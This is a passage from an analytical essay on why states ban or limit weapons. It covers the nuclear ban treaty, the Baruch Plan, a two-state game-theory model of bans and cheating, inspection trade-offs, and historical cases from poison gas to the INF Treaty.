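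The possessors boycotted the talks, which suggests that they would have rejected even a ban with good verification. If verification had been the main obstacle, they could have attended and asked for stricter terms, as the United States asked for exceptions in the landmine negotiations. However, they may also have feared that taking part would lend authority to a treaty on which they would be outvoted.

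### The supporters' reply and the evidence so far

Supporters did not expect possessors to sign at once. They think stigma will work slowly, first on allies and eventually on possessors.

They also dispute the weapons' value. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the Review Conference, said it "defies credibility" that states could keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them, even by accident. If he is right, possessors overrate the weapons because they count the wars deterrence may have prevented but give too little weight to the risk that it will fail.

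The claim that stigma works slowly is hard to test without a deadline. Nine years after the treaty's adoption, most of the evidence is discouraging. ICAN found that the possessors' spending rose by 19 per cent in 2025, and that Britain, France and the United States plan to keep their weapons well into the next century. The treaty's members expressed alarm in their declaration about increasing reliance on deterrence. The treaty might have had some effect, since spending could have risen faster without it.

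Even if the ban led to widespread divestment, that would not show that possessors were losing interest in nuclear weapons. Governments pay for the weapons out of taxes and could turn to state-owned companies, as the Pentagon did for its cluster shells.

The five recognised nuclear states have denied that the ban creates any new norm or contributes to customary international law, the unwritten rules that can bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. These denials are weak evidence that the ban has some influence. The five states may have worried that other governments or courts would think otherwise, but government lawyers make such denials as a routine precaution.

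### Why most states never built the bomb

About two dozen countries keep some capacity to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them, Carl Robichaud notes in Asterisk. If usefulness alone determined which states built the bomb, we might expect every state able to build one to have done so. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country with the ability had yet resisted the temptation. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

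Most other states renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. States that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, but promised not to share the technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other members promised never to acquire the weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they were to get help with civilian nuclear technology.

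The NPT has 191 signatories, and for nearly all of them it works as a ban. America's allies belong to it, although they reject the 2017 treaty. They were willing to go without bombs of their own as long as the United States kept some to protect them.

Robichaud thinks that security guarantees made a big difference. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the United States renewed its promises to protect allies that gave up the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. West Germany and Japan renounced nuclear weapons even though both faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. American protection gave them a substitute for their own arsenals.

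Other measures made the bomb harder or riskier to acquire, or less necessary. Exporters restricted sales of nuclear equipment, the UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a nuclear-free zone, which reassured each of them that its neighbours were not building the bomb.

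Robichaud suspects that a global norm against acquiring nuclear weapons mattered even more than security guarantees, export controls or sanctions. This is hard to show because many states that follow the norm have a nuclear-armed protector or no nuclear-armed enemy. Sweden is a better test because it was neutral and close to the Soviet Union. It was also on a 1963 American list of eight states that might have nuclear weapons within ten years. Sweden gave up the option without a formal security guarantee, though it may have expected American help in a war.

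A defender of the utility argument could reply that guarantees and sanctions worked because they made the bomb less worth having, and that is probably right for most of these states. But it also means that other governments can change how much a weapon is worth to a state without making the weapon any less powerful.

### The states that gave up nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the country had built six. He said his predecessors had feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa and the Cuban troops in Angola, and that South Africa was too isolated to count on outside help.

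When South Africa's government decided to dismantle its nuclear weapons in 1989, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991. It received no security guarantee in return, but disarming helped end its isolation. White rule was also ending, and some observers suspect that the government did not want to leave the bombs to its successors. On either account, the weapons had lost much of their value to the government before it gave them up, which fits the utility argument. South Africa has since joined the 2017 ban.

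In the 1990s, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on their soil in return for economic and security assistance. They gave up less than it appears, because Moscow had kept control over launching the missiles. Still, Russia was among the states that promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, and it has since invaded, so a possessor now considering disarmament would have good reason to doubt such promises.

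### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, officially proposed to give them up. The proposal grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department that March.

Oppenheimer's group thought that inspections alone could not stop a state from secretly making bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own all uranium and run every mine, reactor and plant that could contribute to a weapon. The authority would spread its facilities across several countries, so that no state would get too far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

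President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, partly because Congress trusted him. Baruch made the report's proposals tougher on violators and friendlier to private business. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

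| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | International authority owns all uranium and runs all dangerous facilities | Authority runs dangerous facilities; private firms can mine and refine | States promise not to make or use bombs; two UN committees oversee the agreement |
| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage | Given up in the last stage, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
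| Violations | Openness gives other states warning | Swift punishment, with no Security Council veto | Each state punishes violations under its own laws; the veto remains |

In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the Soviet abstention amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

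### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. One was that both countries wanted the bomb. Stalin was fully committed to building one after August 1945, and Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials wanted to keep theirs for as long as war with the Soviet Union was possible.

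The order of the steps was another obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources first, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining chips were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building any.

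Inspections were also a problem because a survey thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where to strike. Disputes over Eastern Europe and Iran, and the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946, were also worsening relations. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

Only the first of these causes concerns the bomb's value. The others could have prevented an agreement even if both governments had preferred a world without atomic weapons. With a single case, nobody can say how much each cause mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking.

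The American side shows that a government's willingness to give up a weapon can change with its view of the weapon's usefulness. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, at first expected the bomb to strengthen his negotiating position against the Soviet Union. He accepted a plan for international control in late 1945, after finding that the bomb was not helping in negotiations.

American officials also overestimated how long their advantage would last. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed four. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better information would have saved the Baruch Plan. It might have strengthened the case for attacking first. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept the plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

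Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal might have been possible in very different circumstances, for example if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces. Each could then have given up similar weapons at the same time. In 1946, the United States would instead have given up bombs it already had in return for a Soviet promise not to build any.

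## Why states might give up a weapon they value

Equally matched rivals might agree to give up a useful weapon, because part of its value to each depends on the other not having it. A British army memorandum of 1903, quoted in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), illustrates this. The army was considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain a considerable offensive one. If both built, the advantages might cancel out, and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The memorandum favoured building and, Jervis notes, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

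### A model with two states

A simple model can separate what a weapon is worth to one state from what it is worth when both have it. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from the literature. Suppose that two equal states could each acquire a new weapon, and that five quantities matter:

- a is the relative advantage of being the only state with the weapon. The rival loses the same amount.
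- b is the benefit that does not depend on the rival, such as the weapon's use against other enemies.
- r is the cost to each state when both have the weapon, such as the expense of an arms race and a higher risk of war.
- d is the danger to everyone if anyone has the weapon, for example from accidents. It is the same whether one state has the weapon or both do.
- p is the chance that the rival catches a cheater and answers in kind, by acquiring the weapon too.

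The benefits are measured against the best lawful substitute, as in the definition of military utility. If neither state has the weapon, each gets 0.

| Who has the weapon | Result for a state that has it | Result for a state without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state | – | 0 |
| One state | a + b − d | −a − d |
| Both states | b − r − d | – |

Both states prefer a ban to both having the weapon if b − r − d < 0, or equivalently if r + d > b. The relative advantage a does not appear in this condition because it vanishes once both states have the weapon. A weapon can therefore be very valuable to a state that holds it alone and still leave both states worse off when they both hold it.

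Relative advantage matters again when a state considers cheating on the ban. An undetected cheater gets a + b − d, and a cheater whose rival responds gets b − r − d. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − p)(a + b − d) + p(b − r − d) = a + b − d − p(a + r).

Keeping the ban is worth 0, so a state gains nothing by breaking it if p ≥ (a + b − d)/(a + r). This threshold is below 1 exactly when r + d > b. So whenever both states want a ban, detection can sustain it without being certain.

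| a | b | r | d | Only holder | State without | Both hold | Detection needed | Name of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 50% | Chicken |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 11 | −10 | −2 | about 85% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 18 | −10 | 5 | No ban wanted | Deadlock |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 8 | −20 | −5 | about 62% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 30 | −12 | −40 | −25 | None | Stag hunt |

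### The prisoner's dilemma

When a is 10, b is 1 and d is 0, the weapon has high military utility whatever the rival does. Acquiring it improves a state's position by 11 if the rival lacks it, and by 8 if the rival already has it (−2 instead of −10). Each state therefore has a reason to build it, and both end up with −2 when they could have had 0.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) retells the story behind the name, in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both inform.

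Low military utility therefore isn't logically necessary for a weapons ban, since rational states could want to ban a weapon that each finds very useful. They would need good verification, though, because raising *a* from 1 to 10 raises the required chance of detection from 50 to about 85 per cent.

The 50 per cent figure also depends on a threat to build the weapon in response, which a cheater might not believe. When a = 1, a state whose rival cheats loses 1 if it does nothing and 2 if it builds the weapon too. In general, building the weapon in response leaves that state better off only if a + b > r. When a weapon gives little relative advantage, states are less tempted to build it in secret, but they also have less reason to respond if a rival does. They might still respond to discourage future cheating.

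### When no ban is possible

If b rises to 8, each state gets 5 when both have the weapon, so neither wants a ban. Oye calls this Deadlock, and advises scholars to check for it before asking why the two sides in a conflict failed to cooperate. The nuclear powers' claim that deterrence keeps the peace amounts to saying that b is greater than r + d. Their critics think d is much larger than the nuclear powers admit.

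Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies a version of the Deadlock argument to the present. He thinks China and Russia want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it, and that this makes meaningful arms control impossible. But rivals with opposing aims can still both lose from an arms race. Opposing aims rule out a ban only if at least one side prefers an arms race to neither side having the weapon.

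### The stag hunt

A large shared danger can make states want to ban even a weapon with a high b. Raising the danger, d, from 0 to 10 turns Deadlock back into a prisoner's dilemma. At 30, even an undetected cheater would lose 12, so neither state wants the weapon if the other goes without it.

Yet each state would still build the weapon if it expected the other to. A state whose rival has the weapon gets −40 without it and −25 with it, because the danger exists either way but building removes the rival's advantage.

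Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects somebody to leave does better to chase a rabbit too. Jervis applies the story to disarmament, which can fail even if every state prefers it most, because each doubts that the others will disarm.

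Each state does better without the weapon if it is more than about 56 per cent confident that its rival will also go without. If q is the chance that the rival goes without the weapon, then going without it is worth −40(1 − q) on average and building it is worth −12q − 25(1 − q), so going without is better when q is greater than 15/27. Verification is still useful because it reassures each state about its rival, though neither needs to be deterred from cheating.

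Misperception can destroy that reassurance. *The Nuclear Arms Race* argues that the superpowers were in a "perceptual dilemma". Both preferred mutual reductions to every other outcome, as in a stag hunt, but each thought the other would rather arm alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The article proposes a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit, so that each side can show its intentions without taking an open-ended risk. But its new survey evidence is indirect, because it consists of Australian and Israeli legislators' estimates of what Soviet and American leaders wanted.

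### Reciprocity over time

Real states face the same choice year after year, so they have more to lose by cheating. Suppose the payoffs in the first prisoner's dilemma, where a is 10 and b is 1, are yearly. A state that cheats unnoticed for one year gains 11. If its rival then builds the weapon too, each loses 2 a year compared with keeping the ban, so within six years the cheater is worse off than if it had complied.

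Reciprocal restraint lasts because each side expects the other to answer a breach in kind. Scharre and Lamberth think reciprocity matters more than reputation in wartime, when armies hold back because they fear enemy reprisals rather than international condemnation. According to Oye, reciprocity depends on each side being able to detect cheating and respond to it.

Reciprocity fails if a cheater can use its lead to win before its rival catches up. Jervis therefore stresses how much a state would suffer if it kept an agreement and its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence, but a vulnerable one may arm at the first ambiguous sign. American officials debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how vulnerable their country was. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought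 that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

Jervis also points out that leaders cannot bind their successors. A government may be sure of its rival's present intentions and still keep a weapon in case those intentions change.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only two states. In *Multilateral Arms Races*, Zagare finds that adding even a third makes the difficulties many times worse, because each state has to worry about more than one possible cheater. He also finds that a pause can be rational for every state if some of them would gain by stopping together.

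The two states in the model also agree about the danger, d. If a is 10, b is 8 and r is 3, a state wants a ban only if it estimates d at more than 5. A government that estimates d at 4 will refuse a ban, even if its rival estimates d at 30 and badly wants one. The refusal may have nothing to do with distrust, in which case better inspections wouldn't change it.

The assumption that a second holder adds no danger also matters. In the stag hunt, a state whose rival has the weapon gains 15 by building its own. If a second arsenal increased the danger by more than that, the state would be better off not building one.

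Cheating in the model is also a single act, whereas a real state might cheat gradually, in steps too small to provoke a response. Finally, the model has no side payments, although real states can offer trade, territory or protection to persuade others to disarm.

### Why inspections can be dangerous

States often fail to agree on inspections even when both want a ban and good enough detection would sustain it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the risk that inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons will also learn how to attack the base. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

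In their formal model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. Arming takes place over many short periods, so the model allows for gradual cheating. The monitoring state can also offer concessions in return for restraint. A deal that relies only on the monitoring state's own intelligence is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

k is the cost of trying to arm for one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and G is how much better off the cheater would be if it succeeded than if it were punished. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the monitoring state can use these savings to reward compliance. τ is the chance of detecting an attempt before it succeeds, and δ is a number below 1 that reduces the value of future gains and losses. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

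If intelligence alone isn't enough, the arming state can admit inspectors to raise τ. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This holds even for a weapon that one state could build quickly and the other could answer only slowly. With perfect monitoring, cheating would start the same race that would have happened without a deal, and both states would rather avoid the cost. The result assumes that both states know each other's payoffs, which seems optimistic given the arguments over nuclear deterrence.

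Their clearest example is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors. Many of the disputed sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. The office in charge of concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discussed whether agreeing to inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide.

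Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this problem Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted, but less certain that this would have prevented the war, because the US government was already trying to remove Saddam and might have rejected any deal that left him in power. As evidence that thorough inspections were feasible, they cite the Iraq Survey Group's search after the invasion, but by then Iraq was occupied and its government could no longer refuse.

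The same trade-off may explain why governments between the world wars limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or air forces. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows their cases were important, but not how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented.

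Inspections can expose military secrets unrelated to a ban, but there are several ways to reduce this risk. Neutral inspectors could report only whether a state was complying, though the state would have to believe that its rival had not infiltrated the inspection team. Satellites and other remote sensors can make inspections unnecessary. Inspectors can also use equipment that answers one narrow question, such as a sensor that recognises a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

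### Weapons with civilian versions

Verification is harder still when a weapon resembles something civilians use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone can't explain why states have controlled some weapons and not others. The paper argues that two differences matter. One is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might discover.

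They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian versions | Uses | Episodes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Easy to tell apart | Many | 16 | Warships, artillery, armoured vehicles | Many agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
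| Hard to tell apart | Few | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Many | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

States have been able to control nuclear technology even though its peaceful and military forms look alike. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. States could accept these inspections because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspections would let the Soviet Union steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any wider military risk.

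Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology has many uses and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Space technology moved into this zone during the Cold War. In the 1960s, American intelligence agencies were confident they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit had no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both superpowers relied on satellites for many military tasks.

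The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

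Bad relations can't fully explain the first failure. The talks were already stuck before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same two governments had signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles that June. This comparison is more persuasive than the overall pattern, since the dead zone contains only five episodes, and one of them involves motor vehicles, which states may have had little interest in limiting anyway. Vaynman and Volpe also did the technology ratings themselves, knowing how the negotiations had ended, although they used published criteria.

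The two studies also explain the success of the 1970s missile limits differently. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the missiles themselves, which by then looked less like the rockets that launched spacecraft. Both changes made cheating easier to detect, so their effects are hard to separate.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone and suggest that states regulate how others use such technologies rather than whether they possess them.

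### How often agreements include oversight

Wan and colleagues measured how much oversight states have accepted, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels. At the highest level, an independent body can check what members are doing. At the second, members report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with each other. The lowest level, which has no oversight, is the largest group, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements.

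States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the American-Russian treaty New START, has since expired.

Wan and colleagues regard agreements without oversight as fragile, but an agreement may lack formal oversight because each side can already see what the other is doing. Vaynman and Volpe found eight cases in which states relied on their own intelligence to check limits on technologies that were easy to recognise. The 40 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how many agreements a state could break unnoticed.

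Wan and colleagues also argue that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable. The need for trust is doubtful, since states that trusted each other would have less use for inspectors. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer periods. States need some confidence that inspectors won't help a rival attack them, but that requires much less trust than relying on the rival to keep its word.

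Independent verification has a good record where states have accepted it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked at treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of treaty, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. But there were at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and a successful cheater might never have been discovered, so we can't infer from the record how close p came to 1.

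Under weaker inspection systems, inspectors focused on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones, so states may not need to agree on adequate inspections at first, provided they can survive the early failures.

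## Limits on useful weapons: gas, germs, missiles, warships and bombers

Rivals could rationally agree to give up a weapon they both value, but that doesn't show that any have. Chemical weapons are the usual proposed counterexample to the claim that a ban can succeed only if the weapon has low military utility.

### The dispute over gas

Armies had little success with gas at the start of the First World War. The French threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas quickly dispersed in the open air. In January 1915 Germany fired 18,000 gas shells at Russian troops, and the gas turned to liquid in the cold. The first effective attack came at Ypres in Belgium that April, when German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it towards the enemy trenches. Scharre and Lamberth report that the chlorine killed or injured 6,000 French troops and caused a panic.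 The Germans failed to exploit the gap in the French line, partly because they hesitated to advance into the gas. Germany claimed it had kept to the 1899 declaration, which banned gas only in projectiles.

By 1918 the two sides had fired as many as 66 million gas shells, and gas had affected more than a million soldiers. Yet it killed only about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead. Watts concludes that gas made no war-winning contribution. He thinks it can do little more than harass prepared troops or briefly slow them down. Gas can also drift back onto the army that releases it, as happened to the British at Loos in 1915.

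Scharre and Lamberth consider slowing an enemy down valuable in itself. The mere threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in protective gear, which makes it harder to breathe, see what is going on and shoot accurately. Watts himself cites evidence for this, including an experiment in which soldiers who wore such gear in the heat for seven hours made 17 to 23 per cent more mental errors.

The two studies therefore largely agree on what gas does but disagree about whether that makes it effective. Scharre and Lamberth have the better case, because gas can force a whole army into masks, which no ordinary shell can do. But most of that benefit disappears if the enemy replies with gas and both armies have to wear masks.

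### Restraint in the Second World War

France and other major powers joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on condition that its ban on using gas would lapse if an enemy broke it, so they promised only not to use gas first. When the Second World War began, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. They hardly used any on the battlefield, although Germany murdered people with poison gas in its death camps. Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none.

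Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint to fear of retaliation and to armies' experience in the previous war, which had taught them that gas would not dramatically change the outcome. Watts, however, calls the restraint "still-unexplained". Armed forces still saw some use for gas. Britain planned to use it if Germany invaded, but mainly against unprotected dockworkers in captured ports, because it expected ordinary bombs to work better on the landing beaches. The United States considered using gas in an invasion of Japan.

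Scharre and Lamberth present gas as a useful weapon that states have nevertheless managed to control, but they explain the most impressive example of that control partly by saying that gas wasn't very useful. Both claims can be true if gas helps an army when only that army has it, but does little for either side once both use it. In that case, a government gains almost nothing by using gas first if its enemy can respond in kind.

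Later wars mostly fit this account. According to Watts, only six of the hundreds of armed conflicts of the twentieth century involved chemical weapons. Italy used them in Ethiopia in 1935 and Egypt used them in Yemen in the 1960s, both against opponents with little ability to retaliate in kind. The war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s is an exception, since both sides used gas. Governments that had no retaliation to fear evidently thought gas was worth using, so it must have had some military value.

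### The 1993 treaty and its inspections

Many governments refused to go beyond the 1925 rule without verification, which became feasible only as the Cold War ended. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then banned developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons, as well as using them. It did not allow members to make their promises conditional on an enemy's behaviour.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states, carries out routine inspections, investigates alleged attacks and can make "challenge inspections" of suspected violators. It also watches members destroy their weapons. By 2022 they had destroyed 99 per cent of the stocks they had declared.

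Syria used gas before and after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, mostly where people had no protective equipment. It also failed to cooperate with inspectors, so the other members suspended some of its rights. The inspections didn't stop a government that was willing to gas people who could not retaliate.

The membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention is strong evidence against the selection version. The United States and Russia both joined and agreed to destroy their large stocks of chemical weapons, a much bigger sacrifice than most members of the landmine treaty made.

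The treaty still isn't a clear counterexample to the necessity version, because the largest possessors had other ways to deter gas attacks, which was one reason to hold gas. A state with nuclear weapons or a powerful air force can threaten to retaliate with those instead. Nothing replaced gas as a way of forcing enemy troops into masks, but governments could reasonably decide that this benefit was small.

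### Gas compared with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but most states have banned gas while the nuclear powers have rejected a nuclear ban. Scharre and Lamberth think this comparison best shows how states decide what to control. They attribute the difference to military value, which is high enough to outweigh the horror of nuclear weapons but too low to outweigh that of gas.

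The comparison works for possession but not for use, because states have shown more restraint in using nuclear weapons, the more valuable of the two, than in using gas. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while several have used gas. Lamberth and Scharre mention a "nuclear taboo" that has held even against enemies who had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, although they think it may be weakening.

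Gas and nuclear weapons differ in their history as well as their military value. People have condemned poison since ancient times, and states outlawed the use of gas in war almost 70 years before they agreed to destroy their stocks. Scharre and Lamberth also argue that successful rules often build on earlier ones. Nuclear weapons had no comparable history, so a ban on them would probably have been harder to achieve even if they had been less useful.

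### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. His administration thought the weapons were militarily useless. An epidemic can spread to the attacker's own troops and population, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack.

A government that thinks a weapon is useless has little reason to worry about whether its rivals keep it. So the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but included no inspections. Britain, which first proposed the treaty, had said verification was not technically possible. A member that suspected cheating could only consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

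The Soviet Union signed the treaty while secretly building a new generation of biological weapons, and its programme continued into the 1990s. The treaty gave other members no way to detect the programme, and Wasil and colleagues note that defectors eventually exposed it.

Soviet leaders evidently rated biological weapons more highly than Nixon did, and they had some reason to. Watts points out that tiny doses can infect people, that attackers can easily surprise their targets and that defence is extremely difficult. He cites estimates that Japanese germ warfare caused as many as 500,000 casualties in China during the Second World War. Yet he classes them with gas as minimally or questionably effective, perhaps because he is thinking of battles between armies.

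The necessity version predicts the American half of this story. The Soviet half doesn't refute it, because the Soviet Union did not give up the weapons, but it shows the danger of relying on one government's estimate of a weapon's value. The United States could accept a treaty without inspections because it thought cheating would gain little, and it misjudged what its main rival thought.

Later attempts to add inspections failed. The discovery of the Soviet programme helped prompt governments to negotiate an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001, citing the risk to companies' confidential information. Making biological weapons takes the same skills and equipment as developing medicines and vaccines, so inspectors would have had to look closely at legitimate work.

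### The Washington naval treaty

The large warships that five countries limited in 1922 were far more valuable to them than gas or germs. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, and Britain, the United States and Japan were beginning an expensive race to build more. In the Washington Naval Treaty, they agreed with France and Italy to cap their total tonnage of battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers. Britain and the United States could each have five tons for every three tons allowed to Japan and every 1.75 tons allowed to France and to Italy. The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships.

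These cuts reduced security less than the ships' value suggests, because a navy's strength depends on the size of its rivals. A fleet of 10 battleships facing 6 is in much the same position as one of 20 facing 12, and costs half as much. The treaty saved money by removing ships whose main purpose was to match rivals' ships.

The treaty had no verification clause. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments may have expected to notice if a rival was building battleships, which are hard to hide. The limits did not cover cruisers, destroyers or submarines. An attempt to include them failed in 1927, and the five countries did not agree on limits for them until 1930.

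Japan resented a ratio that kept its navy at 60 per cent of the American one. When the powers met to renew the treaties in 1935, Japan walked out and let them expire the following year, after 14 years of naval limits. Britain, France and the United States agreed on new limits among themselves, with a clause that would raise those limits if Japan stayed out. Battleships were not obviously more useful in 1936 than in 1922, so Japan's plans for them seem to have changed instead.

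### The anti-missile treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited weapons that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory with these weapons. Each could defend only two sites, later reduced to one.

A missile shield can make nuclear war more likely. A shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival had left after a surprise attack. The country with the shield would then have more reason to strike first, and its rival would have reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis. Both countries could be safer if neither had a shield, as in the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if both cooperate.

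Each country checked on the other with satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it worried about missiles from North Korea and Iran. A limited missile defense could never have stopped a Soviet attack, but it might stop a few missiles from a smaller country.

It is hard to say how much the two countries sacrificed, because early anti-missile systems worked badly. The United States closed its only site in 1976 after a few months of full operation. The treaty may therefore show that states can give up a weapon they hope will become valuable, rather than one that already is.

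### The intermediate-range missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is probably the best counterexample to the necessity version. After seven years of negotiations, the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Unlike the naval and anti-missile treaties, it banned a whole class of weapon, though only for two countries. Both had recently deployed the missiles in Europe at great expense, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them.

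Such missiles could reach their targets with very little warning, which made an accidental or panicked war more likely, so both sides stood to gain from removing the other's missiles. Inspections helped each country check that the other had kept its promise. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States set up an agency in 1988 to carry out its side of the inspections.

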